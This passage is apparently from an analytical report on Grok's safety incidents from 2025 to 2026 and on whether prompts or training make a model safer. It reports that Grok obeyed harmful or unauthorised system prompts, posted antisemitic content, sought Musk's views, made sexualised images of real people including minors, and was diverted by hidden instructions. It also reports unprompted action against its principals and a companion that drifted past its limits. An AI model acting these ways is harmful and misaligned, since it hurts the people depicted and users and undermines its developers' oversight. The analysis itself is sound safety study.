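xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model, which is where the details would naturally appear. The Grok 4.7 announcement doesn't link to a card, and one is hard to find elsewhere. SpaceXAI offered selected security partners access to the model's "red-team capabilities" by invitation. The company can evidently loosen Grok 4.7's restrictions for some customers, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does so by changing the prompt, switching off a filter or supplying different weights.

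## How safety carried by a prompt can fail

The critics' fourth premise is that a prompt is a less dependable way to make a model safe than training. Grok's public incidents from 2025 and early 2026 help to test this, although a prompt can fail in several ways. An instruction may be missing because xAI never wrote it or someone deleted it, which leaves the model with only its training to rely on. Someone may add a harmful instruction that the model obeys. Or the prompt may contain the right instruction, but the model doesn't follow it.

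Trained refusal could help in all these situations, but only on subjects the training covers. xAI's refusal policy is mostly about crime, and several of Grok's worst failures involved political opinions or insults. More training on the existing policy would have done little to prevent those.

| Incident | Fault in the prompt | Would stronger training on xAI's own refusal policy have prevented it? |
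|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Harmful instruction added | No |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Harmful instructions added | Mostly no, though training against hate speech might have |
| Searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Instruction missing | No |
| Sexualised images of minors, from December 2025 | Ban in place but not effective | Probably in many cases |
| Sexualised images of real adults, from December 2025 | Instruction missing | No |

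### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt for Grok's account on X, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said the edit had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated company policy.

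This is the simplest case of a harmful instruction. Grok followed its system prompt, roughly as its developer had trained it to do. Stronger training in honesty or relevance might have helped, but stronger refusals wouldn't have, because discussing a conspiracy theory isn't on xAI's list of prohibited activities. When users asked about the replies, Grok told some of them that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real and that this conflicted with giving evidence-based answers. A chatbot's account of its own instructions isn't reliable, but these explanations suggest that the edit conflicted with something in the model's training.

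The May edit had also bypassed xAI's normal code review. Something similar had happened in February, when an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. VentureBeat reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, wished the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change". Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

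An employee who wanted to put the same opinion into Grok's weights would have had to alter the training data, wait for a training run and get the new model released. Each step would have given colleagues a chance to notice. By editing the prompt, one person working at night could change what the chatbot told everyone who used it on X.

xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and by promising safeguards so that employees couldn't change Grok without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Soon afterwards Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit was to blame.

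### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new line told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Fortune (2025) reported that by the morning of 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. Later that day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

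xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, one of the two new lines that had seemed the most likely cause, but in its 12 July analysis the company blamed different text. It had run "multiple ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad behaviour stopped. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines it identified. One was the instruction not to be afraid to offend the politically correct. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told Grok to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

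According to xAI, the lines worked together. When a user posted something hateful and tagged Grok, the instruction to reflect the post's tone pushed Grok to reply in the same tone, and the instruction to be engaging discouraged it from declining. Grok's reply would then have joined the thread, where it could influence the next one. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances".

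None of the blamed lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence, and a reviewer could easily have approved them as a way to make replies livelier. The review that xAI promised in May is a good defence against a rogue employee, but it is poor at catching text whose effects appear only when the model uses it. Catching such text requires testing the whole system on hostile threads before release. In Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a task force of US lawmakers asked xAI what safety tests it completes before updating Grok, and whether any of them cover antisemitism.

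Some observers doubted that a prompt could have done this alone. Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a tweak to the system prompt couldn't push other models into Nazism. Bicking added that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, this showed "a much looser approach to model safety" at xAI. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read also thought a prompt edit was generally too weak to change a chatbot's whole personality, and suspected a mixture of a badly worded prompt and new training data.

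Bicking's argument is compatible with xAI's. An ablation can show that this model behaved acceptably without certain lines, but not that a rival's model would have behaved badly with them. Testing that would require giving several models the same prompt and hateful threads, and Bicking reported no such test. It is also unclear which model was running. Willison took it to be Grok 3, while Read relays a tester's suggestion that xAI had quietly switched the account to Grok 4 before the launch. If it had, some of the sudden change could have come from new weights.

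Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which sounds like a fault in training, and later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. He had already blamed training data for some of Grok's other supposed faults. In June, after a complaint that Grok leaned left, he proposed using a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and said other AI models contained "far too much garbage", VentureBeat reported.

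xAI removed the blamed instructions, but it also paused Grok's text replies on X, deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Any of these could have stopped the antisemitic replies, so the fact that they stopped doesn't show that the instructions caused them. xAI's ablations are better evidence, although it gave no figures for them. The added instructions probably triggered the posts, and weak training probably let them become as extreme as they did.

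Stronger refusals of the kind xAI was aiming for would have stopped only the worst of Grok's output. Users got Grok to write detailed fantasies about breaking into a Minnesota lawyer's home and raping him, which a model with firm refusals on violent crime might not have written. xAI's refusal policy doesn't cover hate speech, so xAI would have had to train Grok separately not to praise Hitler.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

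Shortly after Grok 4 came out on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts on X before answering controversial questions. For example, when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's stance.

Nobody found the hidden instruction that people suspected. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that when asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that as xAI's model it should align itself with the company, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Read adds that some of Grok's reasoning mentioned its "stakeholders", a word from its prompt, and counted Musk among them. That harmless word may have contributed to the behavior, but the main problem was that no instruction covered the case.

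On 15 July xAI announced a fix that consisted of more instructions. Grok's answers now had to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also addressed another fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name. xAI told it to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The company later added "even when asked", presumably because some users had got round the first version by asking for a search.

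Refusal training is irrelevant to this incident because the users hadn't asked for anything harmful. A model that declined every question about its opinions would have been worse. Training Grok to form an answer from evidence would have addressed the cause, but xAI was able to remedy the problem through the prompt within a week of launch.

The July fix may not have lasted. In November 2025 Grok's answers to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and able to beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Musk blamed adversarial prompting. Particle News, an aggregator, reported that xAI then edited the prompt to stop Grok from using older posts by Grok, Musk and xAI as context for its answers. The July prompt had already included a similar instruction. xAI may have dropped it or never applied it to the account on X, or the newer model may not have followed it. A prompt edit can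 suppress a tendency but doesn't remove it from the weights, so it can reappear in a new product or when users phrase their questions differently.

### Sexualised images from December 2025

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok edited the pictures and posted the results publicly. Most of the targets were women, but some were children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described images of minors in minimal clothing that apparently broke Grok's own acceptable use policy. In its assessment *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also reported sexually explicit deepfakes that included minors.

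The published safety instructions did forbid this for children. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that xAI had last updated them two months earlier. But the ban covered only users who "clearly" intended to exploit children. The instructions also included the advice to "assume good intent", the line about "teenage" and "girl" that Salvaggio criticised, and a warning against "worst-case assumptions without evidence".

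Suppose someone replies to a photo of a fourteen-year-old by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, without stating a purpose. Grok must assume good intent, so the rule against helping people who clearly intend to exploit children may never apply, and even the word "girl" in the request wouldn't count as evidence of age. Grok might therefore produce the picture while following its instructions faithfully. It is hard to tell whether the model ignored a sound rule or followed one that xAI drafted badly.

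The instructions may not have applied to the images. xAI wrote them for Grok's language model, but a separate model generates the pictures, and the company hasn't explained which safeguards applied when users edited photos on X. Ars Technica's suggestion that the wording made abusive images more likely is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with and without those lines.

The gap was plainer for adults, because none of the twelve prohibited activities in xAI's instructions covers sexualised pictures of a real adult who hasn't consented. A model trained to follow that list perfectly would still have complied with a request to undress a woman in a picture.

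Stronger training could have prevented many of the images of children if it had taught the model to examine the photograph. A text filter can't catch "Put her in a bikini" because the evidence of age is in the picture. A language model that can see the picture could learn to decline whenever the person might be a child, whatever the user's intentions. It would still misjudge some ages, so a developer would also want a separate check on the finished image.

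xAI turned to restrictions outside the prompt. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation to paying users, and PC Gamer later described "additional safeguards and paywall restrictions" on Grok's adult features. Charging money reduces the number of people who can make such images and probably makes them easier to trace. It does nothing to change what the model will make for a subscriber. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, after the paywall had gone up.

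Common Sense Media also found a clearer example of a model drifting from its limits. Grok's apps include animated companions, one of which, Good Rudi, is aimed at teenagers. In long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and gave teenagers access to erotic role-play. If xAI sets each companion's limits in a prompt, as seems likely, those limits became less effective as the conversation grew.

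### Obedience to harmful prompts

The incidents show that harmful instructions can get into Grok's prompt. xAI measured the effect of such instructions in its audit of Grok 4.20, using a tool it built on Petri 2.0, a program from researchers at Anthropic. The tool expanded short handwritten scenarios into detailed ones. The agentic results are below, with and without a system prompt that encouraged the misuse.

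| Cooperation with misuse in agentic tasks | Ordinary test | With a harmful system prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 16% | 0 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 20% | −4 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 32% | +14 points |

Only Grok 4.20 cooperated more often with the harmful prompt than without it. The prompt made no difference to Grok 4, and Grok 4.1 cooperated slightly less often with it. That small drop may be chance, or the prompt's open encouragement may have made the misuse easier to recognise.

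xAI didn't publish the number of scenarios. If it ran 100 in each condition, a gap of 14 points would be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. With 50 it would be about 1.6, and chance would be a serious possibility.

xAI gave no separate measure of the better instruction following that it blamed for the rise, but other results for Grok 4.20 fit the explanation. The model lied less often than Grok 4 in the honesty test, and xAI suggested that better instruction following might be the reason there too. In scenarios where the people Grok worked for were doing something seriously wrong, it took unprompted action against them 14% of the time, down from 23% for Grok 4. A developer has good reasons to want less sabotage, but a more deferential model would produce the same fall. Grok 4.20 was also much easier than Grok 4 to divert with instructions hidden in the material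 it was reading.

A little arithmetic shows why the same skill can make a model safer and more dangerous. Let *t* stand for the model's trained tendency to refuse a harmful request and *k* for how strongly it follows its prompt. Let *s* be the push that the prompt gives: positive for a safety instruction, negative for a harmful one and zero if there is neither. A simple formula for the answer rate is

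1 / (1 + e^(*t* + *ks*))

A model that follows instructions more closely moves further in whichever direction the prompt pushes it, because *k* multiplies both positive and negative values of *s*. The numbers below are invented, with *s* set to 2 for the safety prompt and −2 for the harmful one.

| Answer rate for harmful requests | Safety prompt | No instruction | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
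| Weak training, follows prompts loosely (*t* = 1.5, *k* = 1) | 3% | 18% | 62% |
| Weak training, follows prompts closely (*t* = 1.5, *k* = 2) | 0.4% | 18% | 92% |
| Strong training, follows prompts closely (*t* = 5, *k* = 2) | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |

Suppose a developer improves the model in the first row until it behaves like the second. If they test it only with the safety prompt, they will see the answer rate fall from 3% to 0.4%, and the model will look much safer. But its answer rate under a harmful prompt will have risen from 62% to 92%. Stronger refusal training lowers every figure, but the model still answers more than a quarter of the time under a harmful prompt.

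Harmful instructions needn't influence a model as strongly as safe ones. A developer can train a model to follow its prompt closely except when the prompt asks for something prohibited. xAI tries something related with its safety prefix, which outranks the customer's text. The prefix should help against a customer who writes a malicious system prompt, but it would not have helped in May or July 2025, when the bad instructions came from inside xAI. If a model gives the company's text priority over all other text, an unauthorised edit to that text carries more authority than anything a customer could write. Protecting against such an edit requires limits in the weights that no prompt can lift, or a safeguard outside the model.

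### The case for prompts

The same incidents also show the advantages of prompts, which users can sometimes read and developers can change quickly. Users discovered the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump because they could read Grok's prompt. "Once people pointed out the problematic prompt we immediately reverted it," Babuschkin wrote, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the system was working as it should. The "white genocide" replies in May took a few hours to stop.

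Faults are also much easier to find in a prompt than in a model's weights. In July, xAI took only four days to identify the lines it believed had caused the problem, because it could delete a sentence, rerun the model and compare the results. A fault learned in training is spread across a vast number of weights, which nobody can read like text. To check whether certain training examples caused it, a developer may have to retrain the model without them.

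An error in a prompt can also affect fewer products than a fault in the weights, which would reach every product that uses the model. xAI said the July fault lay in the instructions for Grok's account on X and was separate from the underlying language model. Businesses using the API had their own prompts.

Publishing system prompts helps only if they match the ones in use, and in July xAI's didn't. Babuschkin had written that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Yet outsiders spent several days blaming the published lines for the antisemitic posts, because xAI had never published the ones it eventually blamed. Willison urged the company to automate updates to its published prompts in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Willison also relayed a report that the most expensive version of Grok 4 was hiding its instructions, but later added that this may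 have been a display error.

Trained refusals also fail, and less visibly. Grok 4.1 had refusal training and still answered 5 to 7% of plainly harmful requests in xAI's own test. Outsiders can't inspect xAI's training examples, so they can't spot a bad one the way users spotted the February instruction. Training data would be harder for an employee to tamper with than a prompt, but colleagues might also take much longer to notice the change.

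Premise 4 therefore holds for some dangers but not others. Prompts are more exposed than training to careless or malicious edits, and the audit of Grok 4.20 suggests that this exposure can grow as models get better at following instructions. But training is slower to repair and harder to check. It also doesn't protect against failures on subjects the developer leaves out, so it wouldn't have prevented most of Grok's scandals in 2025.

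The best place for a safeguard depends on how much damage a short failure can do. xAI can reasonably use a prompt to stop Grok from quoting Musk, since a few days of odd answers do little lasting harm. X can delete an antisemitic post after it appears. But if Grok helps with chemical weapons, a repair within hours could come too late, because nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent once a user has saved them.

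## Whether the permissive aim explains the reliance on prompts

In the summer of 2025, Grok 4 refused very little without safety instructions. Critics tend to attribute this to xAI's aim of having Grok refuse less than rival models. But xAI may have come to depend on prompts because it was short of time and staff, because it believed a reasoning model could simply apply a written policy, or because the prompt was the quickest thing to change.

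### What outside critics object to

The best-known critics of xAI's safety work mostly don't blame permissiveness. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued soon after xAI published its August 2025 risk framework that the framework would reduce very little risk. His main concern was misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. xAI's limit for that danger was the 50% lying rate on MASK. Stein-Perlman objected that lying under pressure has little to do with whether a model has goals of its own. A model with such goals might also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

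He thought xAI's safeguards against misuse were also disappointing, but less important. In his view, people who want dangerous help can often get it from models with public weights, and companies can stop offering a model if misuse becomes serious. He also reported that Grok 4 was still answering a plain request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, days after xAI's model card listed an answer rate of 0.00. He suspected that xAI's test included only requests that stated a wish to do harm.

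Stein-Perlman attributed the problem to xAI having only a few safety staff, and said the company might lack the understanding or the will to do better even with more. He didn't argue that a wish for fewer refusals had caused the problem. xAI doesn't appear to have answered him publicly.

In July 2025, two AI researchers raised a different complaint, that xAI had not published safety results for Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to release the model without a safety report, according to Nolan, and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also wanted the results published. The complaint was fair because xAI had promised this kind of disclosure at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, even though Marks worked for a competitor and Google and OpenAI had also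 released models before their reports were ready.

The complaint was about secrecy, though, and how much a company publishes about a model does not show how permissive the model is.

xAI didn't respond to Nolan's questions. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Such tests measure what a model can do, so even good ones wouldn't have shown what Grok 4 would refuse.

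### What former employees say

The claim closest to the critics' argument comes from a former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). According to this person, Musk wanted Grok to be wilder because "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". MEXC later attributed the view to "former staffers", and Tangermann repeated the quotation in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. Both were relaying Field's article, so the claim rests on one anonymous person's account of Musk's motives.

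The same person told Field that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever", which is an exaggeration. Field's other source, who called safety "a dead org", mentioned basic filters for child sexual abuse material, and xAI had by then described refusal training for several models. This other source also explained Grok's turn towards sexual content differently, saying that xAI had let its safety team go and that little review of the models remained.

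Musk responded to the reports by saying that "everyone's job is safety", and argued that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either. This defends having no separate department, but it doesn't address the claim that he sees safety as censorship, or make clear who was supposed to write refusal examples or attack the model before each release.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on a broader range of evidence, from internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told them that xAI's AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. After the scandal over sexualised images, xAI began advertising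 new safety jobs.

The article also has the best evidence that a wish for fewer restrictions reached Grok's training data. xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by summer 2025. One employee said labeling AI-generated nudes was now allowed, and another said a team regularly trained Grok's audio recognition on sexually explicit conversations. Musk was also promoting a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok, which suggests that xAI loosened the rules at least partly to attract users and not only to seek the truth.

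This shows the mechanism critics have in mind, but for adult content, which xAI openly wanted. It doesn't show that xAI trained Grok to be more willing to help with weapons or fraud. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who built tools for training Grok, has given the most detailed inside account, and he blames someone other than Musk. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, states that he warned colleagues in January 2025 that Grok could give usable guidance on bombs and biological weapons, and that in July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions.

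According to the complaint, Kim's supervisor, the xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, resisted guardrails for Grok 4 and called AI safety "useless". It alleges that Ba wanted xAI to reach superintelligence first, regardless of the consequences, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one. According to Fortune (2026), Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he left in February 2026.

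Bellan (2026) pointed out in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* that the suit doesn't blame Musk for the lack of safety. It describes him as expecting xAI to follow the law and test its models properly. This description and the account from Field's source could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Musk could want a ruder, more sexual chatbot and still expect his staff to test whether it would help make anthrax. According to the complaint, Musk's stated goal was for xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke".

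These are allegations by a former employee who is seeking damages, and his case is stronger if his warnings seem to have been right and his boss seems hostile. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that when Kim repeated his claims at a New York City Council hearing in October, a SpaceX manager who was asked about his dismissal replied, "I do not know about that incident".

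Still, the complaint is useful because it describes a motive unrelated to permissiveness. Someone who cares only about building the most capable model quickly won't spend much time on refusals, even if he has no objection to them.

### Four explanations compared

Each explanation leads us to expect something different from xAI's record.

| Explanation for the reliance on prompts | What we would expect | What the record shows |
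|---|---|---|
| xAI wanted fewer refusals | Training data that favours answering, and weak refusals for as long as the aim lasts | Looser data rules for sexual material, but more refusal training on crime |
| Fast releases and few safety staff | Late safeguards, careless testing and failures unrelated to permissiveness | All of these in 2025 |
| A bet that reasoning models can apply a written policy | A policy in the prompt from launch, and fewer refusals with reasoning off | A policy apparently added after launch, and almost as many refusals with reasoning off |
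| Prompts as quick repairs | Prompt edits soon after a problem, then retraining in later models | Several such edits in 2025, and more refusal training from September |

A wish for fewer refusals was certainly a motive. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, and that Musk presented this as part of what made it truth-seeking. Training a model to answer more can also have unintended effects on its weights, as xAI suggested when trying to explain why Grok Code Fast 1 lied so often.

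The best way to test whether the same push weakened refusals of criminal requests would be to read the instructions xAI gave the people who wrote and graded its training examples. If those instructions told them to prefer an answer whenever a criminal purpose was likely but unstated, the critics would have strong evidence. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave xAI zero on all 20 of its training data indicators, one of which covers these instructions, so outsiders can't run this test.

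Haste and a small staff explain failures that a permissive aim can't, such as the English-only refusal tests, the contradictions copied between model cards and the six-week delay to Grok 4's card. Wanting a less restrictive chatbot is no reason to make these mistakes, but a team of two or three people might well make them while the company was releasing a new model every month or two.

Later events don't fit this explanation well, however. Kim says in his complaint that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, and Field's sources described safety as practically abandoned by February 2026. Yet Grok 4.20, which reached the API in March, had the most elaborate refusal training xAI had described up to then. Perhaps the people who left had already done the work, or researchers outside the safety team did it. Either way, the size of the safety team is a poor guide to how much refusal training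 a model received.

The small staff is also hard to separate from the permissive aim. If Musk does regard safety as censorship, that could be why xAI hired so few people to work on it, and the shortage would then be part of the critics' explanation rather than an alternative to it. Kim's account suggests otherwise, because it describes a supervisor who thought safety work slowed the company down. Each version rests on the word of a single former employee, though Kim at least gave his under his own name in a court filing.

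Two statements from xAI give some support to the explanation that its reliance on prompts was a technical bet. xAI credited Grok 4's refusals to reasoning over the policy, and it wrote that the safety prefix reduced the training Grok Code Fast 1 needed.

The timing of Grok 4's safeguards doesn't fit this explanation very well. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI had apparently added the anti-misuse instructions to the system prompt in late August, well over a month after launch. If xAI had planned from the start to rely on a written policy, it would presumably have included one at release. More likely, xAI discovered how well the policy worked while fixing Grok 4, then designed Grok Code Fast 1 around it. Reasoning also turned out to matter less than assumed, since Grok 4 Fast refused plain harmful requests just as reliably without it.

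xAI has used prompt changes as quick repairs. After Grok 4 adopted the "MechaHitler" name and searched for Musk's opinions, xAI announced that it had "tweaked the prompts", Nolan reported. Kim's lawyers make a harsher claim about the antisemitic posts that came just before. They say xAI knew the underlying model had biases that called for better training, but wrote "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" to counter them. xAI's analysis also blamed the instructions, but did not describe them as a substitute for retraining.

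If prompts were temporary repairs, training should have replaced some of what they did in later models, and xAI described roughly that. Its September card for Grok 4 Fast mentioned training on correct refusals, only about two months after Kim says he proposed such training. Ba's alleged resistance therefore either didn't last or didn't decide the matter. But the safety prefix looks like a design that xAI intended to keep, at least for a while, because a temporary repair wouldn't normally come with its own training data and a fixed place above every customer's instructions.

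For Grok 4, haste followed by quick fixes explains more of the record than a desire for weak refusals. The technical bet fits Grok Code Fast 1 better. The permissive aim best explains what xAI allowed, such as sexual material, and the many instructions in its safety text to assume good intent. It may also have made refusing criminal requests a low priority, but there is little evidence for that.

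### The same aim with more training

xAI's record suggests that a permissive aim doesn't force a developer to train refusals weakly. The company still had its truth-seeking aim in the summer of 2026. By then, it said training had taught Grok to refuse, and it was using the system prompt partly to prevent over-refusal.

A single case like this refutes the claim that a permissive aim must produce weak training, but it can't show that the aim had no effect in 2025. To show that, we would need to know what xAI would have done with the same staff and deadlines if it had not wanted a less restrictive assistant.

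Too much else changed between the two periods for the comparison to show whether the permissive aim explains the reliance on prompts. SpaceX bought xAI, Ba left, regulators opened investigations, and the company began to sell Grok mainly for coding and business use. Business customers have little use for a chatbot that insults people, but they complain about refusals that interrupt legitimate work, so "less restrictive" had come to mean something narrower. The comparison also relies on xAI's descriptions of its training, not on a test of Grok with its system prompt removed.

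### Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral 7B, a small model that the French company Mistral released in September 2023, is an older example of a permissive model that relied on a prompt. Its chat version had no built-in moderation, but Mistral offered an optional system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content. Mistral reported that with this prompt, the model declined all 175 harmful questions in a test. The prompt also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots answer general questions, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10. Mistral presented this tradeoff between usefulness and caution as a choice for developers.

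Mistral deliberately combined a permissive aim with reliance on a prompt. But the company was only a few months old and had made the chat version as a quick demonstration, so haste would explain the missing refusal training equally well. Its prompt was also much easier to avoid than xAI's, because anyone could download Mistral 7B and run it without the safety text, whereas xAI could force its prefix on every API customer.

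OpenAI trains its safety rules into its models through deliberative alignment and also uses system prompts. Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. But GPT-5 did very badly against SPLX's attacks until it was given a system prompt, so a large gap between results with and without a system prompt isn't a reliable sign that a developer wanted a permissive assistant or skipped refusal training.

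Grok 4 did worse than GPT-4o in SplxAI's tests without a system prompt. The tests can't show whether that was because xAI wanted fewer refusals or because OpenAI had far more people working on refusals.

Guan and colleagues' result is also evidence that a developer can have both fewer refusals and stronger ones. A model that can distinguish a burglar's request from a locksmith's doesn't need to refuse both. xAI drew on OpenAI's method when it trained Grok 4.20, and it had a commercial reason to do so, because the better Grok is at recognising the few requests it should decline, the more of the others it can safely answer.
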